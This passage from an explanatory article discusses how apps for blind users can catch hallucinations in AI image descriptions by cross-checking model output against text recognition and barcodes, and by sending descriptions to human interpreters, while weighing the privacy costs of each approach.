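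Better help with taking pictures was also the most common request in the survey by Hanuschock and Silverman. One blind respondent, who kept hearing that there wasn't enough light, wanted the phone to switch on its flashlight automatically. Google's Guided Vision already gives directions for moving the phone. A developer could test whether such directions reduce hallucination by having blind users photograph the same labels with and without the directions, then checking the descriptions for invented details.

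An app could also reject a blurred photo before the model describes it, but this check can be wrong too. Seeing AI's document mode reported to one of Alharbi's participants that no image was visible, but its mode for short text could read the same page. The app should let the user override the rejection, with a warning that the text may be unreliable.

### Reading labels with separate software

Text recognition software transcribes printed characters without having to write a fluent description, so its mistakes often look odd. It read "dot com" as "dot corn" and Cheetos as "Heetos" for two of the participants, who corrected such errors without thinking. A vision-language model is more likely to replace an unclear word with one that makes sense, an error that is harder to notice.

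The two methods can check each other. The app could extract every number and product name from the model's description and look for them in the recognised text. If the model gives 500 mg and the text-recognition software reads 1000 mg, the app should report the conflict and ask for another photo. If the software finds no strength, the app should call the model's figure unconfirmed. The check works well only with the full label, because "500" might also appear in an address or a batch number.

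A wrong digit seems as plausible as the right one, so users can't catch these errors as easily as "dot corn". Software can also read the characters correctly but misinterpret them. Seeing AI turned "10/01" on one participant's work document into October 1, when the deadline was January 10. Reading the date as printed would at least have shown that it was ambiguous. Text recognition is also less accurate in some languages. Alharbi and colleagues cite estimates of 99% accuracy for printed English but less than 75% for commercial software reading printed Arabic.

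For packaged products, a barcode gives more independent evidence, because the app looks up the product in a database instead of reading its name from the picture. The last digit of a standard retail barcode is calculated from the others, which lets software reject most misreadings. But the database has to include the product, and one person in the AFB survey complained that their app sometimes couldn't read packages from discount shops. An ordinary retail barcode also doesn't contain the expiry date.

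### Passing the description to a person

In March 2024, Aira (2024) announced Access AI, which describes a photo and answers questions about it. The user can send the description to one of the company's human interpreters, who confirms or corrects it. The service's app listing now calls this option Aira Verify. By July 2025, Aira was also preparing to pilot an AI interpreter that users could choose in the same app as the human ones, according to Braille Monitor (2025), a magazine of the National Federation of the Blind.

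Asking an interpreter to check an existing description takes the user less effort than starting a new call and explaining the problem from the beginning. But an interpreter who has read the description first might be more inclined to accept it. For a medication dose, it would be safer for the interpreter to read the label before seeing the AI's description.

A button also helps only if the user presses it, and users have little reason to request a check of "paracetamol 500 mg", which sounds normal. The app should therefore offer a human check whenever the photo concerns medicine, allergies or large sums of money, even when the description shows no sign of uncertainty. According to *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues*, the review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found that major commercial tools lack both reliability cues for individual outputs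 and warnings that put hazards first. The review proposes a framework that adapts to the task.

Human checks reduce privacy, and they are most useful for the photos that people least want to share. In Hanuschock and Silverman's survey, 60% of those who used AI descriptions would rather have an AI than a human read sensitive text if the tool did not save or share the images. If the tool shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users would still prefer the AI. Comparing models can also reduce privacy, since a tool that uses three companies' models may send a bank letter to all three. The app should tell the user who will receive the photo and let them decline.

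A developer can test the automatic checks in the same way as hedges, by comparing the error rates of flagged and unflagged claims in labelled descriptions. If a check misses wrong doses, the app still needs a person to read medicine labels.
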